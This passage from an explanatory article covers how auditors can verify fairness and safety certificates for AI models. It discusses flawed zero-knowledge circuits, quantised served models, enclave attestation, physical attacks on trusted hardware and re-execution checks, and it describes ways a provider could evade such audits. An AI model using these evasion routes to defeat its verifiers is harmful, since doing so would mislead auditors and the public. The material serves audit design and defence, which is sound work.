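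Arnon and Yogev propose a repair for the known attacks, in which the computation being proved works out the hash itself, and from it the "random" choices. In their version, the prover must first solve a puzzle that takes longer than that computation, and the random choices depend on the solution. The computation is then too short to work them out, while the auditor can check the solution quickly. They proved this secure in an idealised model, and only for protocols with a single random challenge. Sumcheck needs a new challenge in every round, so the theorem doesn't yet cover most proofs about neural networks. Meanwhile, an auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the random points herself in a live exchange.

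Even if the design is sound, the system can accept false results if a programmer leaves out a condition. For example, a proof that 35 rounds down to 3 tens must check that the remainder is less than 10. Without that limit, 35 = 10·1 + 25 also passes, and the lender can round a score to almost anything. Ordinary testing may miss the mistake because proofs of correct calculations still pass.

*AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes a real flaw in OpenVM, software for proving that a program ran correctly. One of OpenVM's libraries accepted a number from the prover without checking its type, so a dishonest prover could forge a proof of any equation of a certain kind. The flaw affected only programs that used this library. An AI auditor found it, people confirmed it, and OpenVM's developers fixed it. Auditors can look for such gaps by feeding the verifier deliberately false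 proofs. A machine-checked verifier like FlashProve's gives more assurance, if the auditor actually runs it.

### The copy of the model

Once the auditor trusts the proof, she has to ask how the whole-number model it covers differs from the one the lender runs. A limit on their disagreements gives a limit on the error in the certificate. If the proved model has a gap of four points, and the two versions make different decisions for at most 1% of each group, the served model's gap is at most

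4 + 1 + 1 = 6 points

The extra two points cover the worst case, in which the served version approves 1% more of one group and 1% fewer of the other. To guarantee a gap of at most five points, the lender would have to prove a gap of at most three. The disagreement rate must also be estimated from a random sample of applicants.

For language models, the difference can be larger and harder to predict. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts per test. The version with weights rounded to 4 bits answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version. Rounding doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two versions also had different text length limits. Toxic replies were about equally common, at 2.4% and 2.6%, but that is only about 12 and 13 replies,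 too few to detect a moderate difference.

If the provider can't serve the model version that the certificate covers, the auditor should test the served version for the certified property. A similar score on a different test doesn't show that the property still holds.

### The data and the rule

Signed records can still be false. Balan and colleagues describe cameras that sign each photograph with a key kept in tamper-proof hardware. If an applicant photographs a forged payslip, the signature is still valid. Cropping the photograph invalidates the signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but anyone who takes over that software can sign anything.

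Even if the records are truthful, the lender still has to turn them into a table for training, and Balan and colleagues found that current systems don't fully verify this step. A credit bureau might sign the date of every payment, but the lender decides whether a payment 30 days late counts as a default. If borrowers in group Q often pay late but eventually pay, a strict definition makes them look like worse risks than they are. The auditor should insist on a published rule for the labels, and the lender should prove that it applied this rule to the signed records.

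The test can be wrong as well. The five-point rule limits the difference between two approval rates in either direction. If a programmer subtracts P's rate from Q's and forgets to take the absolute value, a lender that approves 60% of P and 48% of Q gets −0.12. This is below 0.05, so the lender can produce a valid proof. To catch such errors, the auditor can run the test on invented models that ought to fail, including some that favour each group. She should also draw the audit set herself, after the lender has committed to its model.

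### What many certificates reveal

Repeated proofs can also expose information the lender wants to keep private. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond its statement, but someone can combine several statements to learn more. If the lender always answers whether its gap is below a given value, each answer can halve the range of possibilities. Ten answers would narrow a gap between 0 and 100 points to within 0.1 points.

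Exact results reveal more. If the lender certifies how many of 1,000 applicants it approved, and then how many of the same 1,000 plus one more, anyone can subtract to find out whether the added applicant got a loan. Proved scores can reveal a whole model. Suppose a lender scores applicants by 2·income − debts. Someone with no income or debts would score 0, someone with an income of 1 and no debts would score 2, and someone with debts of 1 and no income would score −1. An outsider who knew the type of formula could work out both weights from these three scores.

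Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't stop people from extracting a model through its answers. Larger models are harder to copy this way. Even a one-bit answer can help an attacker who can ask repeatedly. Naskrecki found that in one encryption scheme, learning whether the system accepted a message gave information about the secret noise.

The lender can limit the damage by agreeing on a fixed list of statements in advance, publishing decisions instead of scores, and restricting how many questions each person may ask. But the auditor has good reasons to want results on several metrics and for many groups. One compromise is to show her the detailed results in confidence and tell the public only whether the lender passed.

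### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware protects secrets without translating the model into equations. Schnabl and colleagues used enclaves, sealed-off parts of a computer that even its operator isn't supposed to read. When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it, and the enclave generates a new encryption key. The hardware signs the hashes and the encryption key with a second key that never leaves the hardware. This signed report is called an attestation.

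The provider checks that the report describes the agreed software and comes from genuine hardware, then encrypts its model so that only this enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with her test questions. The enclave runs the test and signs the result together with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. Later, an enclave that serves users starts only if the model's hash matches the audited one, and it signs each reply together with the prompt and the audit result.

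The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, from 2.04 to 1.84 tokens per second on the same number of processor cores. The price per token was 2.2 times as high, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine. These enclaves had no graphics processor, and the model wrote 202 tokens per second on an ordinary one. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost overhead compared with a graphics processor at 21.7 times, but that figure is for running the model with neither a graphics processor nor an enclave. At their prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics processor, the full difference is about 48 times. They expect secure graphics processors to reduce the difference to as little as five times.

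The scheme requires trust in the hardware vendor, here Amazon Web Services (AWS). Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each party can pick a result it trusts. But this also increases the risk that the model could leak, since breaking one enclave is enough to expose it.

Physical access is a more serious problem, because the machine is supposed to resist tampering by the provider, who may own it. In 2025, the BadRAM attack gave a processor false information about the layout of its memory, and AMD responded with a firmware update. Later that year, researchers bypassed the protections of several chips with cheap devices attached to the memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't designed to withstand such physical attacks. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can produce valid reports for software that never ran.

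Replacing a compromised key can be hard. *The Half-Life of Trust* (2026) notes that attestation on Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips depends on elliptic-curve keys built in at manufacture, which software updates can't change. A powerful quantum computer could recover these keys and forge old reports. If the weakness that AI models found also affects the curves in these chips, an attacker wouldn't need a quantum computer.

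### Combining the methods

A third option is for someone to repeat part of the computation and compare the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic between a data centre's computers and commit to the records. The checker then repeats a random sample of the computations on machines with no outside connection. This doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, but the machine that repeats the work needs access to the model. Differences in rounding also make the results hard to reproduce exactly.

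| Method | What the auditor has to trust | Overhead | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The cryptography and the checking software | 72 to 94 times the processor time of the reply | 400 billion weights |
| Trusted hardware (Schnabl and colleagues) | The vendor, its keys and everyone with access to the machine | 2.2 times the cost on an ordinary processor | 8 billion weights |
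| Re-execution (Liu and Sharma's replay of training steps) | The program that records the run, and the luck of the sample | At most 1.19 times the running time | 2.02 billion weights |

The overheads aren't directly comparable, since the first two are for running a model and the third is for training one. The method with the highest overhead has the largest model because a prover can take minutes and work through the weights in segments, whereas an enclave has to hold the whole model while it answers.

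*AViD Workshop 2026*, from a May 2026 workshop hosted by the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, also describes size as a limit for trusted hardware. Current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes, and give only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. The machines therefore need enclosures that prevent tampering or at least record it. Signed reports from a data centre's chips are unlikely to be enough if a hostile government controls the data centre.

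For such cases, the workshop discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power use from outside. These give only a rough picture, perhaps enough to tell training from ordinary use, so they reveal few trade secrets. They could also help detect computation that the provider didn't declare, which a proof about declared computation can't do.

The workshop report concludes that meaningful assurance will probably require a combination of hardware, cryptography and outside measurements, because each fails in different ways. Many of the methods aren't ready for large-scale use, but a small lender could already try a simple combination, with an attestation for every decision and a zero-knowledge proof for a random few and for any applicant who asks. A lender with a stolen chip key could then swap models only until a random check caught the swap.

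Combining the two methods helps the auditor only if she requires both checks to pass where both apply. If passing either is enough, a cheat can attack the weaker one. The methods also have to be independent. If the chip's signatures and the lender's commitment to its weights rely on the same weak elliptic curve, breaking that curve would defeat both methods.
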